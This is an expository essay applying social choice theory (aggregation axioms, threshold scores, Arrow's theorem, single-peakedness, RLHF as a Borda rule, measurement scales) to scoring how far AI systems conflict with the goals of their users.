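Sakamoto's working paper *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, revised 2025) distinguishes two aggregation axioms. Quantitative aggregation lets a fixed number of people, say ten, outweigh one person's small loss if each gains enough, however large the population is. Ratio aggregation requires the gainers to make up a fixed share of the population, say 10%.

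Quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto even without copying or transfers. Suppose there is one badly off person and 190 well-off people. Suppose also that non-aggregation lets the badly off person gain 3 when each of the others loses 1, and that quantitative aggregation lets any ten people gain 5 each when one other person loses 1. After six exchanges of the first kind, the badly off person has gained 18 and each of the others has lost 6. The 190 then split into 19 groups of ten, and each group makes the second exchange with the badly off person, who loses 19 in total while each of the others gains 5. No exchange made things worse, yet everyone ends up with 1 less than at the start, which is worse by weak Pareto.

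This proof fails for ratio aggregation, because a population contains only a few separate groups that each make up a tenth of it. But adding replication invariance and the transfer principle restores the impossibility. Sakamoto shows that even the transfer principle is unnecessary if the required share is small enough for several groups to take turns, and if the badly off person's total loss over those turns exceeds one large gain.

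A stronger non-aggregation axiom drops the poverty and affluence levels and requires that, for every gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should accept. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with anonymity, replication invariance and a stronger Pareto axiom. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the second-worst off if those are tied, and so on.

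### Rankings that satisfy both principles

Without replication invariance, both principles can hold. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of the geometric Gini ranking, in which the best-off person has a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight exceeds all the others combined, so the number of better-off people never matters. But copying everyone in both groups can reverse the ranking. A group of two people with 5 each has a score of 15, while a group with one person at 3 and one at 10 has a score of 16. After both groups are doubled, the scores are 75 and 66.

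Sakamoto objects that rankings of this kind give almost no weight to most people in a large population and violate ratio aggregation. Suppose each weight is only 1% smaller than the one before it, and the ranking uses the square root of each person's well-being. Then a million people with well-being of 100 each rank above a population in which 999,000 people have 300, another 999 have 100, and one has 90.

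Sakamoto's alternative adds a special term for people below a poverty threshold θ. For *n* people with well-being $u_i$, the value of a distribution is

$$w\sum_{i:\,u_i<\theta}(u_i-\theta)+(1-w)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i.$$

The first term is a sum, so one person's poverty counts the same whatever the population size. The second is an average, so a loss of 1 for every well-off person lowers it by at most 1, however many there are. Sakamoto shows that this ranking can satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, the transfer principle, ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation together. The result assumes that the last two use the same large amount *a* and small amount *b*. The inequalities imply that a suitable weight *w* exists for every population size if the gainers' share is at least (*b*/*a*)². If *a* is ten times *b*, for example, a share of 1% is enough.

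### From well-being to losses

These results apply to misalignment if each person's loss from conflict takes the place of low well-being. A better distribution then has a lower score, and the worst-off person has the largest loss. This works well for the 1,000 users because each has exactly one assistant and one loss.

In a mixed population, conflicts are between pairs of agents, so calculating an agent's loss requires a rule for combining its conflicts. Averaging them would hide a grave conflict before any theorem applied. A person in total conflict with one agent and none with 999 others would have an average loss of only 0.001. Taking the largest conflict avoids this, but ignores how many agents the person is in conflict with.

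The transfer principle also requires a difference of 0.1 to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale and for every person. If going from 0.8 to 0.9 ruins someone while going from 0.1 to 0.2 only annoys them, the principle has no clear meaning for conflict values.

Another difference is that a loss cannot fall below 0, whereas the well-being in Sakamoto's theorems has no ceiling. In the example with 191 people, the well-off must lose 6 units and remain well off, which is always possible if they start high enough. People with a loss of 0 can take on only a limited amount of extra conflict before it stops being trivial, so a proof fails if it needs more steps than that limit allows.

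### Four responses to the 1,000 pairs

The following table adds a third case to the opening example, in which every pair has a conflict value of 0.4.

| Score | One pair at 1, the rest at 0 | Every pair at 0.002 | Every pair at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Power mean, *p* = 2 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Share of pairs at 0.5 or more | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
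| Threshold sum plus average | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.36 |

The maximum ranks the grave conflict above the trivial ones, but also above 1,000 conflicts of 0.4. If the worst conflict stayed at 1, resolving all the others would not lower the score.

A power mean raises each conflict value to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 2, the single grave conflict counts as far worse than the trivial ones. But with more than 250,000 pairs, a conflict of 0.002 in every pair would again count as worse than one total conflict. With *p* = 3, this would take more than 125 million pairs. A higher power brings the score closer to the maximum, but for any fixed power, enough trivial conflicts will outweigh a single grave one.

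Counting the pairs at or above a threshold of 0.5 ranks the opening example correctly, but it gives a score of 0 to a population in which every conflict is 0.4. It also counts a conflict of 0.5 the same as a total one. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss a more refined threshold rule, which ranks distributions by their total shortfall below a poverty line and considers other well-being only to break ties. This rule satisfies replication invariance but violates their aggregation axiom when the gainers are above the line. If it were applied to misalignment with the line at 0.5, reducing one conflict from 0.51 to 0.505 would justify raising the other 999 from 0 to 0.5. *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy* (Nakada and Sakamoto, 2024) shows that thresholds are typical of rankings that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the transfer principle but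 lack continuity.

The last row adapts Sakamoto's ranking. For *N* pairs with conflict values $x_j$ and a threshold *T*, the score is

$$w\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\,x_j-T)+(1-w)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j.$$

The table uses *T* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1. This score is continuous and puts all three cases in a plausible order. Even with a billion pairs, a uniform conflict would have to exceed 0.055 to count as worse than one total conflict.

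### The price of a threshold

The mixed score counts grave conflicts by number and small ones by share, so copying every pair can reverse its rankings. With ten pairs, a conflict of 0.4 in every pair scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.14 for one total conflict. With a hundred pairs, 0.4 in every pair still scores 0.36, but ten total conflicts score 0.59. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but allow that inequality might be more alarming in a larger population because more people are badly off. That reasoning seems stronger for a score meant as a warning, because ten ruined users are worse than one even if the company has ten times as many users.

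The score can also improve when someone is sacrificed. If every pair has a conflict of 0.06, the score is 0.054. If the company removes these conflicts by putting one user in total conflict with their assistant, the score falls to 0.051. Sakamoto acknowledges the same problem with well-being, where a society can prosper at the expense of one miserable person, and suggests capping how much the well-being of the better off can count. Large gains above a certain level would then count for almost nothing. A misalignment score has a simpler remedy because conflict values cannot exceed 1. Raising *w* to 0.5 ensures that conflicts below the threshold never outweigh a total one, though 1,000 conflicts of 0.49 would then count as less serious than a single conflict of 1.

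With a lower threshold of *T* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.1, halving one total conflict outweighs adding any number of new conflicts of up to 0.05. Improvements of 0.2 in any three pairs also outweigh a worsening of 0.1 in a fourth, whatever the number of pairs. The score therefore satisfies versions of non-aggregation, quantitative aggregation and weak Pareto together. It can do so because the conflict scale is limited; the combination is impossible when well-being has no ceiling. But the results now depend heavily on the exact threshold. In a population of 1,000 pairs, 100 conflicts of 0.06 outweigh one total conflict, while no number of conflicts of 0.05 does, however large the population.

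### For and against full aggregation

Defenders of full aggregation would accept the mean's ranking of the opening example if the conflict values measure harm correctly. The essay *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that valuing people independently means feeling a separate loss for each person harmed, which anti-aggregationists fail to do. On this view, each further user's annoyance adds as much to the sum as the first user's. If the conclusion still seems absurd, perhaps 0.002 is too high a value for a slightly overlong answer. At 0.0000001, the 1,000 annoyances would add up to one ten-thousandth of a total conflict.

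Opponents reply that no single person suffers the total. Each of the 1,000 users has a trivial complaint, and only the user with the emptied account has a serious one. Still, most non-consequentialists, according to Steuwer (2020) in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, let numbers count between similar harms but hesitate when very many minor harms compete with a few grave ones. Limited aggregation is meant to reconcile these two attitudes. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that reasoning from the standpoint of individuals itself leads to a partly aggregative view.

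Limited aggregation also has consistency problems. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart responds to Horton's argument that every such view has one of two flaws. Either a losing group can become the winner when both groups gain claims, even though it gains fewer and weaker ones, or merging two losing groups and merging two winning groups can reverse the result. Hart considers the second flaw unavoidable but tolerable, and thinks limited aggregation can avoid the first, which would be devastating. The mixed score has a flaw like the second, since its ranking of ten pairs can reverse when ten such groups merge. A developer could therefore choose one version of an assistant after testing it on small groups of users and a different version after testing it on all of them together.

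Rejecting aggregation may also weaken the case for preventing catastrophes that are unlikely to affect any given person. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that plausible doubts about aggregation conflict with longtermism, defined here as the view that we have compelling moral reason to prefer interventions aimed at the far future. The 1,000 users present a similar problem if each has an independent 1-in-500 chance of losing their savings. Entering 0.002 for every pair gives a mixed score of 0.002 with the threshold at 0.5, as if the risk were a trivial annoyance. Scoring each possible outcome first and then averaging gives 0.10, because on average two users lose everything. A score with a threshold therefore needs a conflict's severity and probability as separate inputs.

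## What Arrow's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorems about grave and trivial losses start from a number for each person. The best-known impossibility result in social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, uses only each person's ranking of the options from best to worst. Some political theorists take it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Arrow's theorem does not rule out an aggregate misalignment score, but it does show how much the score depends on having more information than rankings.

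### The conditions and the theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that take a ranking of the same options from each member of a fixed, finite group and return one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
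- Weak Pareto: if every agent ranks *x* above *y*, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each agent orders *x* and *y*. If some agents change their minds about *z* but nobody changes their order of *x* and *y*, the group's order of *x* and *y* stays the same.

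Under Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. With only two options, majority voting satisfies them all, so the theorem doesn't limit a developer who compares just two versions of an AI system. Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles* that the group must also be finite, since an infinite group need not have a dictator.

### Why the conditions clash

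*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a short proof, for rankings without ties, that any rule with an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence either has a dictator or produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. Here, a set of agents wins *x* against *y* if the group ranks *x* above *y* whenever those agents do and everyone else ranks *y* above *x*.

1. A set that wins one pair wins every pair. Suppose the set *G* wins *x* against *y*. Let its members rank the options *z*, *x*, *y*, and let everyone else rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. The group puts *x* above *y* because *G* wins that pair, and *z* above *x* because everyone does. To avoid a cycle it must put *z* above *y*, although only *G* does so. By independence, *G* therefore also wins *z* against *y*, and similar steps cover the other pairs.
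2. It follows that if we divide the agents into two sets, exactly one of the two wins.
3. Take a winning set *S* that contains no smaller winning set. Suppose it has two or more members, and split it into two parts. Neither part wins, so by step 2 everyone outside the first part wins, and so does everyone outside the second. Now let the first part rank *z*, *x*, *y*, the second part *x*, *y*, *z*, and everyone else *y*, *z*, *x*. The group puts *x* above *y* because *S* does, *y* above *z* because everyone outside the first part does, and *z* above *x* because everyone outside the second part does. This is a cycle.
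4. So *S* must be a single agent. Suppose some winning set *T* leaves this agent out. Let the agent rank *z*, *x*, *y*, let *T* rank *y*, *z*, *x*, and let everyone else rank *z*, *y*, *x*. The group puts *x* above *y* because the agent does, *y* above *z* because *T* does, and *z* above *x* because everyone does, which is another cycle. Hence every winning set includes the agent. Whichever side the agent takes on a pair, the opposing side can't win, so the agent is a dictator.

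For three voters and majority rule, step 3 produces the paradox Condorcet described in 1785. D'Antoni also works through the three-voter case by hand. There are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to turn three strict rankings of three options into one. Weak Pareto and independence leave only eight candidate rules. Three are dictatorships, and the other five, including majority rule, produce cycles.

### Three versions of a voice assistant

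To apply the theorem to misalignment, we can treat possible AI systems, or possible policies for one system, as the options. Each agent ranks these options from least to most in conflict with its own goal. The rule must then combine the agents' rankings into one, from least to most misaligned with the group as a whole.

Suppose a child, a parent and a grandparent have to choose between three versions of a voice assistant. The table gives each person's conflict value with each version on a single issue.

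| Version | Child | Parent | Grandparent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

From least to most misaligned, the child ranks the versions A, B, C, the parent B, C, A, and the grandparent C, A, B. The child and the grandparent find A less misaligned than B, and the child and the parent find B less misaligned than C. But the parent and the grandparent find C less misaligned than A, so majority voting does not identify a least misaligned version. Averaging each version's positions also produces a tie, because all three averages are 2.

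Issues can take the place of agents, so that each issue gives a ranking of the AI systems by how much conflict they cause on it. A dictator is then an issue whose ranking always prevails, which seems less objectionable than a dictatorial person. For example, a carmaker could reasonably rank its vehicles by how rarely they hit pedestrians and consider other traffic rules only to break ties.

Even an agent who meets Arrow's definition of a dictator may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, a committee member who always copies the person sitting next to him. If the committee has three members and votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side. An AI assistant that always adopted the ranking of one of its two users would be a dictator in the same sense. However, the theorem is about rules that must also handle cases where the assistant disagrees with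 both users, and in those cases a dictator does override everyone else.

### What changes when conflict has degrees

The pairwise conflict score can rank the three versions. If every stake is 1 and only the version changes, it gives the same ranking as the averages in the table. B is the least misaligned, then C, then A. This goes against the majority that prefers A to B, but the child and the grandparent prefer A by only 0.1 each, while the parent prefers B by 0.8.

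With all stakes at 1, the score satisfies a natural counterpart of each of Arrow's conditions. It accepts any conflict values, and ranking by a numerical score can't produce a cycle. If everyone has less conflict with A than with B, A gets the lower score, and no single agent always determines the order. The order of A and B doesn't depend on C, because C's conflict values don't affect the scores of A and B.

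Arrow's theorem does not apply because rankings alone do not determine the score. If the grandparent's conflict with B rises from 0.6 to 1, nobody's ranking changes, but B's average rises to 0.43 and C becomes the least misaligned version. Under Arrow's independence condition, such a change could not affect the result.

To use degrees this way, we have to assume that a conflict of 0.1 means the same for the child as for the parent. Arrow rejected such comparisons because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to cover different assumptions about what we can measure and compare. Suppose we give up the comparison and instead rescale each person's values so that their best version gets 0 and their worst gets 1. B then averages 0.44 and A averages 0.58. If the family discards C and rescales again, A averages 0.33 and B averages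 0.67. Dropping a version that nobody was going to use reverses the order of A and B, so this method violates independence.

The theorem also does not forbid assigning a number to a single profile, meaning one combination of the agents' rankings, because independence only restricts how a rule's results for different profiles relate to each other. The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering but need not demand that it resemble the old one. Single-profile versions of the theorem replace independence with the requirement that if the agents divide over *x* and *y* exactly as they divide over *z* and *w*, the group must treat both pairs alike. There is no reason to require this of a score that uses degrees of preference, because the same people may care very little about the choice in one pair and a great deal about the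 other.

Someone who has only rankings could instead relax the ordering condition, so that *x* may tie with *y* and *y* with *z* while *x* still beats *z*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows gives power to an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree and can each block any result that goes against their own strict preference. Numerical scores can't be relaxed this way, because if *x* and *y* have equal scores and so do *y* and *z*, then *x* and *z* must too.

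### When majorities do not cycle

Arrow's proof relies on certain combinations of rankings. If those never arise, majority voting can satisfy all the other conditions. The economist Duncan Black identified the most famous case, single-peaked rankings, in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that each agent has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Versions of a content filter, arranged from lenient to strict, might fit this pattern. The middle one of any three versions is then nobody's least favourite. In the family's cycle, every version is somebody's least favourite, so the rankings aren't single-peaked however we arrange the three.

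If the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. If the number is even, ties can prevent majority voting from giving a ranking, but adding one imaginary voter with a fixed, suitably chosen ranking solves this problem.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) checked how often majority cycles occur in real data. It treats metrics such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank language models. The data cover 23 older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and majority cycles occurred in 51 of those subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length.

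That figure overstates how common cycles are in a typical comparison, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics. In a broader test, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, for 3,486 settings. Across all settings and subjects, majority voting produced a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. In 1,426 settings, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects.

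Much of this order comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics in the broader test count correct answers and differ mainly in how strictly they treat formatting. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of the 415 settings that used only these four metrics, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 settings (33%) that included speed or length. The next table shows the same pattern for sets of three metrics, counting each subject separately.

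| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Rankings are also more likely to be single-peaked when there are few models to rank. Three random rankings of three models are single-peaked 78% of the time. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 41% to 30%. In another benchmark, OpenML, where the metrics are accuracy and two kinds of computing time, none of the 80 datasets was single-peaked.

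People, companies and AI systems with different goals are probably more like accuracy and speed than like four ways of marking the same exam, so the lower figures seem the better guide to misalignment. The comparison is loose, because metrics are not agents. Single-peaked rankings are plausible if people disagree mainly about one thing, such as how cautious an assistant should be, but much less plausible if they disagree about privacy, price and convenience all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

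Failing to satisfy single-peakedness isn't always a serious problem. None of the 80 OpenML datasets was single-peaked, but half had a consistent majority ranking, and in 61 one model beat every other model. In those 61 cases, a developer who only has to choose one system can ignore any cycle among the others.

### How badly a rule breaks a condition

Rules that average each option's positions avoid cycles but violate independence. The best known is the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models with this rule on high school world history and then added Llama-2, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped in the speed ranking. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair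 of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Under Arrow's conditions, a rule that fails once in a million elections counts the same as one that fails in every election. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) instead define two measures from 0 to 1 for a given rule and set of rankings. To measure stability, they remove each candidate in turn, apply the rule again and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. A value of 1 means no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means every removal reverses it completely. To measure respect for majorities, they find the pair of candidates on which the smallest share of voters, *M*, agrees with the result. The value is 1 if *M* is at least one half, and *M*/(1 − *M*) otherwise. It is 0 only if the result contradicts a unanimous preference.

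Sana and colleagues applied five voting rules to 1,070 Scottish local elections and found that the Borda rule most often had the highest score on each of two measures, stability and respect for majorities. In a 2022 local election in Renfrewshire, it scored 0.93 for stability and 1.00 for respecting majorities, while plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.80 and 0.44. They connect their finding with a recent result by the economist Eric Maskin, who used a weaker version of independence to single out the Borda rule. His version lets a rule also consider how many candidates a voter places between two others, which roughly indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

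In these terms, Arrow's theorem is that a rule is a dictatorship if and only if its stability is 1 and its respect for majorities is above 0 for every set of rankings. This restatement follows directly from the original theorem and doesn't show how close to full stability a fair rule can come. The theorem again doesn't apply to the pairwise conflict score. For the three versions of the voice assistant, the score's stability is 1, because removing a version never changes the order of the other two. Its respect for majorities is 0.5, because only one person in three agrees that B is better than A. Every possible ranking of the three versions gets 0.5 because of the cycle.

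Sana and colleagues decline to describe independence and weak Pareto as fairness axioms, partly because a voting rule that favours majorities may leave a large minority without representation. This is a serious limitation for measuring misalignment, because a ranking of AI systems could respect every majority even though the top-ranked system is in total conflict with 49% of the people.

### A target for an AI system or a score for a group

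Researchers who apply Arrow's conditions to AI usually want to know what an AI system should do. Their work, surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), combines people's preferences into a target for the system, such as a reward to maximise in training or a policy for choosing responses. An aggregate misalignment score instead combines conflicts into a description of the group, which may include the AI system itself.

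A target and a score can vary independently. Suppose 100 people are divided between two mutually exclusive goals for an AI system, and the system adopts the majority's goal. The target is the same whether the majority is 51 people or 99. But the pairwise conflict score, counting the system as an agent and setting all stakes to 1, is 0.50 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. If the people split 50–50, the score is the same whichever goal the system adopts, so the score can't help choose the target.

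Arrow's conditions can be used to evaluate targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, the usual method ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does. It therefore violates independence, and adding several near-copies of one answer can change how other answers score. Real reward models are less flexible, which can lead to violations of weak Pareto as well. For reward models that add up weighted features of a response, researchers have proved that training can score a response below another even when everyone prefers the lower-scoring one.

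If majority preferences form a cycle, any single target overrules some majority. One proposal in the survey, the maximal lottery, chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat it more often than it loses to it in majority comparisons. For the family, it would use each version of the assistant a third of the time. The average conflict would be 0.40, compared with 0.30 for always using B, because the lottery depends only on who prefers which version and not on how strongly.

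Methods for choosing a target can also use degrees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by the weights they give to features of a decision, and each possible AI system by its average effect on those features. A person's benefit from a system is the weighted sum of these effects, and one can look for the system with the largest total benefit, if necessary with a limit on the harm to any individual or group. Like the pairwise conflict score, this method avoids Arrow's theorem by adding up degrees across people. But it selects a system to build and does not measure how much people still disagree.

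The distinction also affects what data are worth collecting. If each person compares two responses once and each response is chosen equally often, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly favour one response and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't separate these cases, but that two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions. A developer who wants only the highest average benefit can choose either response in both cases, but the cases differ for a misalignment score because the first group has no conflict and the second is evenly divided.

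## Which averages the measurement scale permits

The pairwise conflict score avoids Arrow's theorem by adding up degrees of conflict, which makes sense only if the degrees are measured on a suitable scale and one agent's numbers mean the same as another's.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theorists classify scales by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so we may replace the numbers with any others in the same order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, we may change the unit and the zero point, which replaces every number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive. On a ratio scale, such as mass, the zero point is fixed, so we may change only the unit, which replaces *x* with *ax*.

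Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. A meaningful statement can be false. For example, the claim that someone weighs a thousand times what they weighed last year is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

Comparisons of averages have to pass the same test. Suppose three people rate their conflict with two AI systems on an ordinal scale with five labels, numbered 1 to 5. One system gets 3, 3 and 3, and the other gets 1, 1 and 5. The means are 3 and 2.33, so the second system looks better. But only the order of the labels matters, so we could number the worst one 10 instead of 5, which would raise the second system's mean to 4. Its median is 1 with either numbering, compared with 3 for the first system.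 Comparing medians is therefore meaningful on an ordinal scale, but comparing means is not. On an interval or ratio scale, comparing means is meaningful too, if all the numbers are on the same scale.

When the numbers come from several scales, Roberts and colleagues require that changing each scale independently never make a true statement false or a false one true. Many familiar averages don't meet this requirement.

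### How a change of units reverses a ranking

Suppose a user loses time and money to conflicts with an AI assistant. The user loses 0.2 hours and $60 a week with version X, and 0.5 hours and $40 a week with version Y. If we measure time in hours and money in units of $100, the losses are X = (0.2, 0.6) and Y = (0.5, 0.4). If we measure money in units of $50 instead, the second number doubles for both versions.

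| Average | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, $100 units | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic mean, $50 units | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean, $100 units | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean, $50 units | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Under the arithmetic mean, X is the less misaligned version with one unit and the more misaligned version with the other. Under the geometric mean, X is less misaligned with both units, because doubling one of the two numbers multiplies every version's geometric mean by √2, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

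The same thing happens with real data. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* compares pollution in the Netherlands in 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255, but if phosphorus is measured in a unit one tenth as large, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit.

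Geometric means are not always safer than arithmetic means. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, a German article on environmental indicators, consider the average temperature of Berlin and New York on two days. Berlin warms from 20°C to 30°C while New York cools from 27.5°C to 18°C. The arithmetic mean rises from 23.75°C to 24°C, and it also rises in Fahrenheit. But the geometric mean falls in degrees Celsius and rises in kelvins, because the two scales have different zero points.

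Conflict values and stakes run from 0 to 1, but someone still has to decide what counts as 1 on each issue, and that decision works like a choice of unit. If 1 stands for a loss of two hours instead of one, the versions become X = (0.1, 0.6) and Y = (0.25, 0.4). Their means are 0.35 and 0.33, so the ranking again reverses, although every number is still between 0 and 1. Welsch makes a similar criticism of environmental indices that divide each variable by its largest observed value. New data can change that value, and with it the comparison. An external standard avoids this problem, but the choice of standard is still arbitrary.

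### Cardinal measurement without comparison between agents

Economists call a person's well-being cardinal if it is measured on an interval scale, so that we can compare the sizes of that person's own gains and losses. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when well-being is cardinal if we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the theorem for a finite group of at least two agents and a finite set of at least three options. Each agent has a number for each option, and a rule turns every possible table of these numbers into a ranking of the options. The theorem relaxes Arrow's conditions so that the order of two options may depend on the agents' numbers for those two, not only on their rankings. Even so, no rule can satisfy these conditions and also keep the ranking the same when each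 agent's unit and zero point change separately.

The main step is to show that the extra information is useless. In the example of the family choosing between three versions of a voice assistant, the child's conflict values are 0.1 with A and 0.2 with B. We are permitted to multiply the child's numbers by 8 and subtract 0.7, which turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.9. B's average then rises from 0.30 to 0.53 while A's stays at 0.50, so rescaling the child's numbers is enough to reverse which of the two has the higher average.

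Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general argument. If an increasing function φ changes an agent's numbers for two options from *u* and *v* to φ(*u*) and φ(*v*), a change of unit and zero point can do the same. We multiply by

$$a=\frac{\varphi(v)-\varphi(u)}{v-u}$$

and then add φ(*u*) − *au*. For any two options, a rule that ignores each agent's unit and zero point must therefore ignore everything except the order of the agent's two numbers. That leaves only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies. The child's number for C could reveal whether the difference between A and B was large by the child's own standards, but independence forbids using it.

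A ratio scale can avoid the impossibility, because changing the unit alone cannot turn two numbers into any other two in the same order. Baccelli points to rules that meet all the other requirements when every number is positive and is on a ratio scale, even if each agent has a separate unit. Under further technical conditions, these rules raise each agent's number to a positive power and multiply the results. With equal powers, they give the same ranking as the geometric mean.

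In the family, replacing A with B doubles the child's conflict, divides the parent's by nine and multiplies the grandparent's by 1.2. The product of these factors is about 0.27, so B has the lower geometric mean. Because the factors have no units, we can combine them without knowing how one person's unit relates to another's. However, the rule still compares people, since it treats one person's doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 as cancelling another's halving from 0.8 to 0.4, and this comparison is not obviously fair. Baccelli concludes more broadly that satisfactory social choice requires comparisons between people, though not always direct comparisons of their well-being.

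### What each kind of comparison allows

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules become possible once people are comparable. Their theorems rank options by people's well-being. To apply them to misalignment, we can use each agent's loss from conflict instead, with higher losses being worse.

Suppose agents' losses have a common unit but separate zero points, so that we can compare changes in loss between agents but not levels. Then the only rule that satisfies anonymity, independence and strong Pareto is to compare options by their sums of losses. Under strong Pareto, one option ranks above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

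Suppose a rule for two agents counted losses of (0.2, 0.6) as worse than (0.4, 0.4). Because each agent's scale has its own zero point, we can add 0.2 to the first agent's losses and subtract 0.2 from the second's without changing the ranking. The rule must then count (0.4, 0.4) as worse than (0.6, 0.2). By anonymity, (0.6, 0.2) is exactly as bad as (0.2, 0.6), so (0.4, 0.4) must also be worse than (0.2, 0.6), which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that (0.2, 0.6) is better leads to the same contradiction, so the two must tie. The same holds for any two cases with equal sums, and strong Pareto then implies that a case with a larger sum is worse.

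If levels are comparable but units are not, we can tell who has the larger loss but not by how much. We may then apply any increasing function to the losses, as long as it is the same for everyone. Sums no longer work, because the choice of function can change which sum is larger. Squaring the losses in (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) gives sums of 0.40 and 0.32, while taking square roots gives 1.22 and 1.26. Kevin Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that if people count equally, the rule must depend only on the loss at a single position in the order from worst off to best off. A mild equity requirement then selects the worst-off position.

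The next table adds results from Blackorby and Bossert's survey. All the rules treat agents equally. The last two rows also assume that there are at least three agents and that agents unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

| What is comparable between agents | What we may still change | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each agent's unit and zero point | None |
| Changes in loss | The common unit, each agent's zero point | Sum |
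| Levels of loss | The numbers, by a common increasing function | One position, such as the largest loss |
| Changes and levels | The common unit and common zero point | Sum, or largest loss first |
| Changes, levels and ratios | The common unit | Sum of losses raised to a positive power |

The fourth row requires a little equity, and the sum in that row may leave ties for another criterion to break. The last row requires continuity. "Largest loss first" is leximin.

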